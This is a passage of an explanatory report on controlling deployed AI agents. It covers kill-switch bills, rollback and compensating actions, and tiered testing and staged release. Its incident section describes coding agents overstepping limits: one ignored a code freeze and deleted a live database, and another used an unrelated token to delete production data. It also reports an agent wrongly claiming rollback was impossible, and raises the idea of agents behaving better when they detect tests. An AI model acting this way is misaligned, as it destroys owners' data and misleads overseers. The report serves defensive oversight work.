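The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this could leave out the breach that preceded the bill, because that breach began in a developer's internal test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

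In September, US Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the country. Under his bill, the company that owns the model would decide whether to use the switch, whereas the House bill would let the government order a shutdown. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

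Paul argued that the requirement was too open-ended, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The objection left the bill alive but forced Kennedy to use the slower ordinary procedure. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already cited an Associated Press survey of Congress in which members of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

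**United Kingdom.** MPs and peers have tried to add shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May, 11 MPs supported Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, which would let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises, and take corrective measures before resuming. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords.

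The government rejected the Clement-Jones proposal on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). This objection is a strong reason to doubt that a British switch could contain a foreign model. It is weaker against the argument of Andrea Miotti of Control AI, the campaign group behind Sobel's amendment, who wanted the power for attacks launched from UK data centres.

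On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is intended to help understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that further rules will follow after consultation with industry.

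## Undoing what the agent has done

In the constructed example, stopping the refund agent after 45 minutes ends the fault, but by then the agent has issued $1,800 in wrong refunds and emailed 45 customers about them. The retailer may need all three of the repairs that people call "rollback": restoring an earlier version of the agent, restoring data that the agent changed, and offsetting effects outside the organisation.

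Researchers have paid little attention to ways of undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. It reports that methods for undoing a completed outside effect, such as a payment, are even rarer.

### Restoring the agent, the data and the outside world

To restore an agent, an organisation needs versioned configuration, which means saving each combination of model, instructions, tools and permission rules under a new number and never overwriting an old one. In the constructed example, version 14 of the instructions worked and version 15 introduced the fault, so operators switch back to version 14, which takes a minute or two.

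Operators have to restore the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory together. If a new refund tool caused the fault, restoring only the old instructions won't fix it. The agent's memory can also preserve a fault, such as a saved note that all kettles are defective. Operators should test the restored version before relying on it, because the vendor may have changed the model in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also point out that agents can act differently on identical prompts.

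Restoring data relies on snapshots and transaction logs. A snapshot is a complete copy of a database at one moment, and a transaction log lists every later change in order. To return the database to its state at 13:59, for example, the software loads the last snapshot before then and repeats the logged changes up to that time. Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps for customers, lets them restore a live database to any second in the past seven days by default.

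Replit also warns in its instructions that restoring the live database does not change the app's code, and that rolling back the code does not change live data. A customer who does only one of these could end up with an old program reading data in a newer format.

Effects outside the organisation need compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the idea in a 1987 database paper and called it a saga. A long job is split into smaller steps, each paired with another step that offsets it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the offsetting steps for those it has already completed.

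Designers should choose the compensating action for each tool before release, because staff dealing with an incident may not know what a payment company allows. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command-line program driven by a language model, proposes that developers write an "undo" routine for every call to an outside service, wherever undoing the call is possible. The response to each call would state the conditions for undoing it, including any deadline. If one service relies on several others, the earliest of their deadlines would apply. This software is still a proposal, so for now the retailer has to collect the deadlines itself.

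For the constructed agent, the list could look like this, assuming the payment system holds each refund for 30 minutes before settling it.

| Agent's action | Compensating action | Deadline | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | None, unless details reached someone else | None | Anything the agent passed on |
| Issue a refund, still pending | Cancel the payment | 30 minutes after issue | A disappointed customer |
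| Issue a refund, already settled | Reclaim the money | Set by the payment company's rules | Refunds that the retailer cannot recover |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | None, but sooner is better | The customer has read the first email |

### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the latest moment to which an organisation can restore its data. Anything recorded between that moment and the failure is lost. The recovery time is how long the organisation takes to get the system working again. Organisations usually set a target for each and choose their backups accordingly.

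If a database takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. every night and fails at 11 p.m., the recovery point is 21 hours before the failure. If the hypothetical retailer takes one snapshot just before its agent starts work, a failure at the end of the day destroys the records of 1,200 tickets. With hourly snapshots, the retailer would lose at most 60, and with a transaction log copied elsewhere every minute, it would lose about one.

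If the recovery time is four hours, 240 tickets wait. At two minutes each, staff need eight working hours to clear them.

The retailer should also keep backups for longer than it could plausibly take to notice damage. An agent that damages a few records a day could go unnoticed for more than a week, and by then a seven-day backup window would no longer include an undamaged version. Replit's window is seven days, but customers can shorten it to six hours to save storage, or extend it to 28 days on the more expensive plans.

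These calculations assume that the backups survive the failure. An agent with enough access can delete them along with the data.

### When coding agents deleted live databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The app used one database for both testing and live data.

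The agent then said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July, a day after announcing the deletion, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work", in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The agent did not have access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess. Staff should check with the provider or the backup system whether they can recover data, because a wrong answer from the agent might persuade them to give up.

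Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups existed and that customers could restore a whole project with one click, as The Stack reported. The company also began separating testing databases from live ones.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev, describes a deletion in February 2026 that reached the backups. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a file listing what exists, but Grigorev had left it on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates.

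Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. He then copied the old file to the new computer, and the agent started using it. The file described the real infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his course platform. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed the platform, the automated snapshots and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

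Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including a table with 1,943,200 rows. To get a faster response, Grigorev had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill.

The third case is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

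Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane lost access to those too. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said restoring the deleted database took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the recovery time therefore went on finding someone who knew about the right backup. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data.

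| Case | Backups the agent deleted or hid | Source of the restored data | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Apparently none | Replit's own rollback | About a day after Lemkin's first post |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Automated snapshots | A snapshot only AWS could see | 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Backups on the deleted volume | Railway's offsite copy | More than 30 hours |

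All three customers got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane recovered theirs from copies they had not known existed. Other customers had less luck. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery became public, a customer who had deleted data inside a working database asked for the same help. Railway answered in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that these were "two very different scenarios", because its safeguard covered only the deletion of whole volumes. Organisations should therefore not rely on backups that their provider has not promised.

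Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited, though only to a workspace, project or environment, and concedes that the sign-up steps led users towards the broadest kind. Neither describes a token that could manage only web addresses, which is what least privilege required here.

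Grigorev has since moved some of his backups to storage that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes, so he knows roughly how long a restoration takes. The query confirms that the database opens and that the rows in one table can be counted, but it would not detect damage to other tables.

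He also turned on deletion protection, which blocks accidental deletion. He acknowledges that anyone with the right permissions can turn it off, and that could include an agent. At least one copy should be in an account the agent has no credentials for.

### Why restoring a whole snapshot can make things worse

If an agent deletes an entire database, restoring the latest snapshot is usually the right response. The refund fault is different, because nearly everything in the retailer's database is correct.

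Suppose the constructed fault begins at 14:00, staff stop the agent at 14:45, and the retailer's website takes ten orders a minute. If staff restore the database to 14:00, they erase 450 valid orders and the retailer's records of the 45 wrong refunds. The payment company still sends the refunds, but the retailer no longer has its own record of which customers to reclaim the money from.

PocketOS had this problem after restoring its three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe had its own records and kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

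A mistaken restoration can also be hard to reverse. On Replit, restoring a live database to an earlier second replaces the current data, and the customer cannot return to it. Restoring a daily backup keeps the current data, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to recover it.

The retailer should therefore take a new snapshot of the database before changing anything, even though the data contains the errors. It can then load the older snapshot as a separate copy, compare the two and correct only the records the agent got wrong.

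### Reversing the 45 refunds

Once the agent has stopped, the retailer can work through the repair in this order:

1. **Stop new effects.** Staff freeze all the agent's pending refunds with one command. Cancelling them one at a time would let another refund settle every minute.
2. **Find every affected record.** Staff search the audit trail for all refunds issued under version 15 of the instructions. A search by time could miss some. If a leftover token had let the agent continue for another hour, a search ending at 14:45 would find 45 of the 105 wrong refunds.
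3. **Put the reversals in order.** Staff cancel the pending refunds, then reclaim the settled ones, and then write to the customers.
4. **Look for later changes.** Before each reversal, staff check whether somebody has already dealt with the refund.
5. **Verify the result.** Staff compare the outcome with the payment company's records and account for all 45 refunds and the full $1,800.
6. **Resume.** The owner approves a restart with version 14, at reduced speed.

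Sagas normally run compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (2025), a multi-agent planning system, records the dependencies between steps and uses them to decide the order. The wrong refunds don't depend on each other, so deadlines matter more. Without a freeze, staff should cancel the oldest pending refund first, because it will settle next. Within each ticket, they should deal with the payment before the email, even though reverse order would put the email first, because the correction has to include what happened to the money.

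Staff can check for later changes by comparing a record's current value with the value the agent wrote. If the two match, staff can normally restore the value from before the agent's change. If they differ, someone has changed the record since, and a person should look at it. For example, a customer might have reported the mistake by phone, and an employee might have reclaimed the $40 already. An automatic reversal would take another $40.

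The rule can fail when the record is unchanged but others have acted on it, for instance if an accountant has included the refund in a report. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar difficulty with agents working at the same time, since reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

In the constructed example, the 30 refunds from the last half hour are still pending when staff freeze them, so cancelling them saves $1,200. The other 15 have settled. The retailer recovers $400 from ten of these and loses $200 on the other five, because the customers don't respond or the payment company rejects the claim. If each of the 15 claims takes ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, the retailer spends $75 to recover the $400.

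All 45 customers have received an email that they may have believed and acted on. The retailer can only send a second email explaining the mistake and saying whether it has cancelled the refund or wants the money back. Some customers may argue that the first email was a promise, so the retailer should get legal advice on the wording of a correction before it has to send one.

The length of the hold determines much of the loss. The table assumes that staff freeze the payments 45 minutes after the fault begins and that the retailer always loses a third of settled refunds.

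| Hold before settlement | Cancelled | Settled and reclaimed | Lost | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 15 | $600 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 20 | 10 | $400 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 10 | 5 | $200 |
| 45 minutes | 45 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

If staff need another 15 minutes after the stop to find the freeze command, a 30-minute hold gives the same result as a 15-minute one, and the loss doubles to $400. A one-hour hold would leave enough time even then. Customers would wait slightly longer for their money, but card refunds often take days anyway. The payment system should enforce the hold so the agent cannot skip it. The hold only helps if someone notices the fault before it ends, so a retailer that learns of faults from its monthly accounts gains nothing from a one-hour hold.

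### Research systems that let agents undo their work

Several research groups are adapting the database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The results become final only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for every step. *Cordon* (2026) describes how a system could do this by recording the agent's reversible local changes and holding back outside effects such as emails. The system then checks the whole task, including whether the agent had the authority for it, before releasing anything.

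Other systems let the agent act and reverse its actions later if necessary. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, summarises two of them. STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. SagaLLM has a language model generate the compensating actions when it plans the task. This is convenient for tasks nobody has planned for, but a badly written compensating action could cause new damage. The hypothetical retailer has only three tools, so it can write its own compensating actions.

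*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can undo them and whether it can delay them. In the paper's example, an agent booking a holiday reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately, because the system can cancel them later, although the hotel may charge a fee. The system holds the confirmation email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

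The group tested Atomix on simulated retail customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or unfinished effects. When each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%). Six other methods, including a saga, did so for between 0% and 7% of tasks.

A simpler method, replaying the task from a saved checkpoint, did almost as well, succeeding in 16 of the 30 tasks. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix. The case for Atomix is stronger for actions that cannot be undone, because restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but cannot recall a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

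That result depends on the developer labelling the email tool correctly, because Atomix sends emails at once if they are marked as reversible. Atomix also has to handle every action the agent takes, so an agent with another route to the email server could bypass it. The prototype runs as a single program on one machine, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that it prevents duplicates after a crash in a larger system. They also deliberately used extreme failure rates.

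*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again may pay twice. The study ran each task with and without the fault, giving 2,880 pairs across 12 workflows. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. Of the tasks they could normally complete, they recovered correctly from the fault in only 46.7%.

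Simple retrying caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Adding keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4% of trials, because only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. Those three workflows had no duplicates. For wire transfers, the share of correct recoveries rose from 65% to 100%.

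Sah and colleagues tested too few workflows to establish that keys help overall. Their main study used two small open models, with three and eight billion parameters, although they report the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial models. A version of their own undo method recovered in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% for retrying. In the test, this version could not check whether the original action had gone through, which suggests that a record of the agent's requests is of little use without access to the other system's records.

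The constructed retailer's payment system already gives similar protection, because it checks for an earlier refund on the same order before it pays. Keys help less when a fault interrupts a multi-part change. Retrying, keys and the undo method all failed in the workflows where Sah and colleagues tested this.

Recovery can also mean choosing between several imperfect outcomes. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) introduces a test with 50 scenarios, including exposed personal data, lost files and malicious programs. The paper counts a recovery as good if people would judge it to be good. Reclaiming $40 from a bereaved customer might be technically easy for a refund agent, but the retailer would probably rather lose the money.

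All of these tests used benchmark tasks, so they don't show how often such systems would prevent losses in a working business. The five-plane paper acknowledges that rollback is the part of its design furthest ahead of the software that organisations run.

### Actions that need a safeguard beforehand

Backups and compensating actions cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read. For these, the organisation has to stop mistakes before they take effect, with a delay, a dry run or an approval. The five-plane paper proposes that organisations decide in advance which actions they cannot fully compensate for and require explicit authorisation for them.

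A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the interface that the PocketOS agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. A safeguard therefore has to cover every route to an action, including rarely used ones. Somebody also has to receive notice of the planned deletion, or the 48 hours will pass without anyone looking. Delays are unsuitable for some deletions, such as removing personal data that an agent has published by mistake.

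A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Grigorev first noticed a problem when Terraform's dry run, called a plan, listed far too many new resources. Nobody reviewed a plan before the later "destroy" command. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

For the constructed agent, the retailer could run version 15 on the previous day's 1,200 tickets with payments and emails switched off. The agent would normally refund about half of them. If it tried to refund all 1,200, staff would discover the fault before it cost anything. The test would catch this fault because it affects every ticket, but a fault triggered only by an unusual message might not show up in a single day's tickets.

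Human approval suits actions that are rare and severe. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. When Prisma's database software detects that an agent is running one of its most destructive commands, it blocks the command until a person consents. The company considers even this insufficient and says its newer version makes it impossible to start such an action. Prisma is promoting its own product, but its doubts about consent fit the evidence that people approve most of agents' requests.

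The retailer cannot have a person approve 1,200 emails a day, but it can delay them. If the system sends each confirmation only when the refund settles, a 30-minute hold would cut the number of customers who receive a wrong email from 45 to 15, and a one-hour hold would cut it to zero. The retailer can still acknowledge each request immediately with a neutral message.

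## Checking that each control works before and after release

Suppose the example retailer's checklist has a tick next to "staff can stop the refund agent". The tick might mean that a manual describes how to stop it, or that staff stopped it during a busy hour last week and the payment system recorded no refunds afterwards. A reviewer needs to know which, so each tick should come with its evidence, a date and the agent version it applies to.

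### Four grades of evidence

Assessors of conventional cyber security already rank evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* rates a policy document or a verbal assurance as "poor" evidence that a control works. A screenshot of the system's settings is "fair", and checking the settings in the system itself is "good". Only a simulated attempt to do what the control should prevent is "excellent".

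Agents may behave differently with real customers than in a test, so they need one more grade. Merging the two grades for settings leaves four: written down, configured, tested and measured in operation. The table applies them to three items on the hypothetical retailer's checklist.

| Grade | Identity: the agent acts under its own identity and can refund only the card that paid | Kill switch: staff on shift can stop all the agent's refunds within five minutes | Rollback: staff can restore the last good version and reverse wrong refunds |
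|---|---|---|---|
| Written down | The registry names the agent, its owner and its limits | A procedure lists the steps and who may take them | A list gives the compensating action and deadline for each tool |
| Configured | The payment system's settings require a token naming the agent, order, amount and card | Shift staff have permission to use the switch, and the payment system checks the registry before every refund | Version 14 is in storage, the 30-minute hold is on, and one backup is out of the agent's reach |
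| Tested | The payment system accepts a valid request, then refuses it with another program's key, an expired token or a different card | Staff stop a copy of the agent with tickets open and payments queued, and the last refund comes within five minutes | Staff create 45 wrong refunds in a test system, restore version 14 and account for every refund |
| Measured in operation | Every agent refund in last month's payment records matches a valid token | Logs give the time of the last refund after each real stop and unannounced rehearsal | Records give the recovery time and the money lost in each incident and rehearsal |

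A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If staff stop an idle agent, which has no open tickets, queued payments or valid tokens, they learn only that the process ends. They would miss the leftover token that cost the retailer $2,400 in the earlier example.

For the identity item, a tester might request a refund to a new card for an invented order. The payment system refuses, but perhaps only because the order doesn't exist. The tester should start with a valid request that succeeds, then change one detail at a time.

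Teams often tick the rollback item because the backup software reports a completed copy every night, although nobody has ever restored one. Even a real restoration can mislead if staff run it on a quiet test database. That database has received no customer orders since the snapshot, so the test can't show that restoring the live database would erase valid orders.

Controls still need testing when they are monitored in operation. If the payment system refused no requests last month, the agent may have behaved well, or the check may be switched off. The retailer needs a test to tell which, and the operating record to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

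The result also needs more detail than pass or fail. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide uses seven outcomes, including "alternate control", when something else meets the same objective, and "no visibility", when the assessor could not see enough to judge. The retailer would often need to record "no visibility" if a vendor hosted its agent. Under the guide, an owner who accepts the risk of missing a whole safeguard gets no credit for that safeguard, and approval for an exception lasts at most a year.

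### Testing before release

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows the organisation's procedures, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors and unusual cases. For the constructed agent, testers could do this as follows:

- **Task accuracy:** compare the agent's decisions on past tickets with those of experienced staff.
- **Policy adherence:** include large claims and customers with many earlier claims, and see whether the agent asks for approval.
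- **Tool use:** check the order number, amount and card in every refund request, and whether the agent read the order before paying.
- **Robustness:** withhold the confirmation of a payment and see whether the agent pays twice.

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a web browser the way a person does, including on applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent added personal details that the application did not need, which a test that only checked for a completed form would have missed. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received.

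Testers also need to know what a forbidden answer looks like. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal business data to employees not authorised to see it. Knovel used seven accounts across four business areas and asked indirect questions over several turns. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, because a leaked revenue figure is hard to recognise without the real one. Testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. IMDA's account describes the method but not the results.

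#### Adversarial tests

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people play attackers and careless users. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend basing the scenarios on a threat model and testing the agent at several levels of autonomy. They also suggest running the same prompt several times, because an agent that refuses a bad request once may agree to it on a later attempt.

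Scale AI, a company that sells such tests, starts by listing about 15 kinds of harm, with safe, bad and borderline examples of each. It then runs automated prompts before bringing in human testers. The company says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that its human testers got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time over a multi-turn task. One vendor's figure for one client is weak evidence about other agents, but it is a reason to test whole conversations. The retailer's testers could simulate a friendly customer who asks for a little more in each message.

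#### Whole-system tests

The refund agent depends on the payment system, the email server and the ticket queue, and a fault may appear only when they run together. IMDA recommends testing whole workflows in an environment close to the live one, and testing agents separately and together. The cyber agencies add chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system. The retailer could disconnect the authorisation server halfway through a ticket and check that payments stop.

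A realistic test can do real damage if the agent has real tools. For the constructed agent, the dummy payment system from the stop rehearsals is a sensible compromise, as long as it enforces the same limits as the live one. If testers switch those limits off for convenience, the results won't show how the live system behaves.

IMDA suggests judging test results with fixed checks for structured steps and with a person or another language model for free text. A script can check whether the agent refunded $40 to the right card, but not whether its email promised a replacement kettle. If a model judges the emails, staff should check a sample of its verdicts, including some emails it passed.

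### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the constructed agent handles 300 independent test tickets without a wrong refund. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n tickets is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tickets are checked and all are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 12 wrong refunds a day at 1,200 tickets a day. To lower the bound to one wrong refund a day, or 1 in 1,200, the retailer needs about 3,600 clean tickets. If staff take two minutes to check each ticket, 300 tickets take ten hours and 3,600 take 120 hours.

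Any errors in the test raise the bound, so the retailer needs more cases to reach the same assurance.

| Wrong refunds found | Upper bound after 300 cases | Cases needed to bound errors at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 a day | About 3,600 |
| 1 | 19 a day | About 5,700 |
| 2 | 25 a day | About 7,600 |

The number of test cases should depend on the risk the owner has accepted. In the earlier example, the owner assumed that the agent gets 2% of tickets wrong, or 24 a day. If the agent handles 149 test tickets without an error, the owner can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%. But an agent with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 22% chance of passing this test. A good agent is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some errors. In 3,600 tickets, for example, it could make up to 57 errors and still have a 95% upper bound below 2%.

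An agent can have a low overall error rate and still fail often on the riskiest tickets. A random sample of 300 tickets contains only about 30 from the riskiest tenth. If the agent gets all 30 right, its error rate on such tickets could still be as high as 9.5%, or about 11 of the 120 that arrive each day. The retailer should therefore test more of the riskiest tickets and report their results separately.

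These calculations don't apply to attacks. Customers make claims without knowing which ones confuse the agent, but an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again. The retailer should treat even one successful attack in 3,600 attempts as a fault to fix.

### Why test cases may not represent live work

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the tickets the agent will get. Testers can easily break the independence assumption by writing 30 messages in ten versions each. If the agent handles one version of the broken-kettle story correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so the test contains far fewer than 300 independent cases. Repeating a ticket is still useful for checking whether the agent decides consistently, which IMDA also recommends.

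Past tickets come from customers who were writing to people. Once customers know that software decides, some will try stories they would not have told an employee, and the ones that work may spread online. The mix of tickets also changes with the season and the product range, so a test set from March contains few tickets about unwanted Christmas presents.

If the retailer's staff rewrite the instructions until the agent passes all 300 test cases, those cases no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar tickets. The retailer should hide some cases from the instruction writers until the final test.

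More test cases don't help if the agent detects tests and behaves better during them, because 3,600 artificial tickets would share the same telltale signs. Running the agent on live tickets before it is allowed to make payments reduces the problem.

### Staged release

For a staged release, IMDA suggests controlling who can use the agent, which tools it can use and which systems it can reach at each stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuously evaluating an agent to decide when to expand or reduce its access and autonomy. Neither document gives thresholds, so the figures below are only an illustration for the constructed agent.

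| Stage | What the agent does | Most it can pay out in a day, at $40 a refund | Advance when | Retreat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside staff | Decides every ticket, but cannot pay or send email | $0 | It makes at most 57 errors in 3,600 tickets, and none involves the wrong card | Not applicable: staff correct the fault and start a new count |
| Limited autonomy | Handles 120 ordinary tickets a day, and staff check each refund during the 30-minute hold | $4,800 | It meets the same standard over 30 days, and staff have stopped it and rolled it back successfully | Staff find eight errors in a day, or any refund to the wrong card |
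| Wider autonomy | Handles 1,080 tickets a day alone, while staff approve the riskiest 120 and check 120 others | $43,200 without approval | The owner approves a new task or tool, which starts at the first stage | Staff find eight errors in a day's 120 checks, or any refund to the wrong card |

In the first stage, staff should decide each ticket before they see the agent's answer, or automation bias may lead them to agree with it. When their answer differs from the agent's, a second employee should judge both without knowing which came from the agent, because staff make mistakes too. The agent would handle 3,600 tickets in three days, but the retailer should run this stage for longer so that it covers weekends and at least one sale.

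The limited stage takes 30 days to collect as many tickets. It provides evidence the first stage cannot, because the agent now sends real payments and emails and customers react to them. Moving directly from 120 tickets a day to 1,080 is a large step, so a cautious owner would add a stage in between.

At an error rate of 2%, eight or more errors in 120 checks would happen by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 10%, the threshold would move the agent back a stage on about nine days out of ten. The owner should set these figures before release, because people are tempted to explain away a bad day once the agent is saving money. As with stopping and restarting, any employee on shift should be able to move the agent back, but only the owner can move it forward.

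For example, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025, for use only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The developers could not connect the agents to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections, and had testers attack these safeguards. In the next phase, it is extending the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors, and adding approved tools one at a time.

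GovTech also changed its controls during the rollout. Because developers were having to approve so many commands, it let them use sandboxes (isolated environments) where agents can run some commands without approval. This is reasonable because the sandbox limits the damage from a bad command. But the case study gives no error rates or thresholds for entering the next phase, so other organisations that copy the sequence will have to set their own criteria.

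Another of IMDA's cases has the same gap. Employees at Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, read outsiders' messages before passing them to the company's first public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but the account does not define how safe the agent must be before that happens.

### Which changes reopen the checklist

Test evidence applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which events trigger a review, including model updates, new tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. The Digital Transformation Agency also advises them to monitor for changes in the agent's constraints and authorisations.

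IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as small prompt improvements, may go through a lighter review, while model updates and changes in autonomy may need a full one. A lighter review could miss a fault like the one in the constructed refund example, where version 15 of the instructions may have been only a sentence longer than version 14. Because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, even a minor prompt change should go through a dry run on past tickets.

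A longer list of triggers comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and runs a certification scheme for them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, adds changes in memory, approval thresholds, hosting, customers and scale. AIUC recommends identifying which risks, controls and tests a change affects and repeating only those, provided the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. For the hypothetical retailer, this could work as follows:

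| Change | Items to reopen |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Accuracy, policy, tool-use and adversarial tests, and the rollback item |
| New wording in the instructions | A run of past tickets, plus tests of the rule that changed |
| New tool, such as issuing vouchers | Risk scoring, permissions, compensating actions and staged release for that tool |
| New payment company | Token checks, the 30-minute hold, the stop test and deadlines for reclaiming money |
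| The retailer starts selling $900 laptops | The $40 average, spending limits, approval rules and the accepted loss |

A model change by the vendor is the hardest case, because the retailer may not know about it. The contract should require notice and, if possible, let the retailer stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. The retailer can then run both versions on the same 3,600 past tickets and review only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 90, the review takes staff three hours, compared with 120 for all the tickets. The review shows which version is better, but it misses errors that both make.

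If the new version passes, it should start at the limited stage. If the vendor has already switched without notice, the retailer should move the agent back to that stage until the tests are finished. If the vendor withdraws the old model, version 14 of the agent no longer exists in full, and the rollback item fails even though that version's instructions are still stored.

The retailer could run 50 fixed test tickets every morning to detect unannounced changes. This would reveal a change that affects many tickets but could miss one that affects few, because the error rate could still be nearly 6% even if all 50 tickets pass.

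### Self-assessment and internal audit

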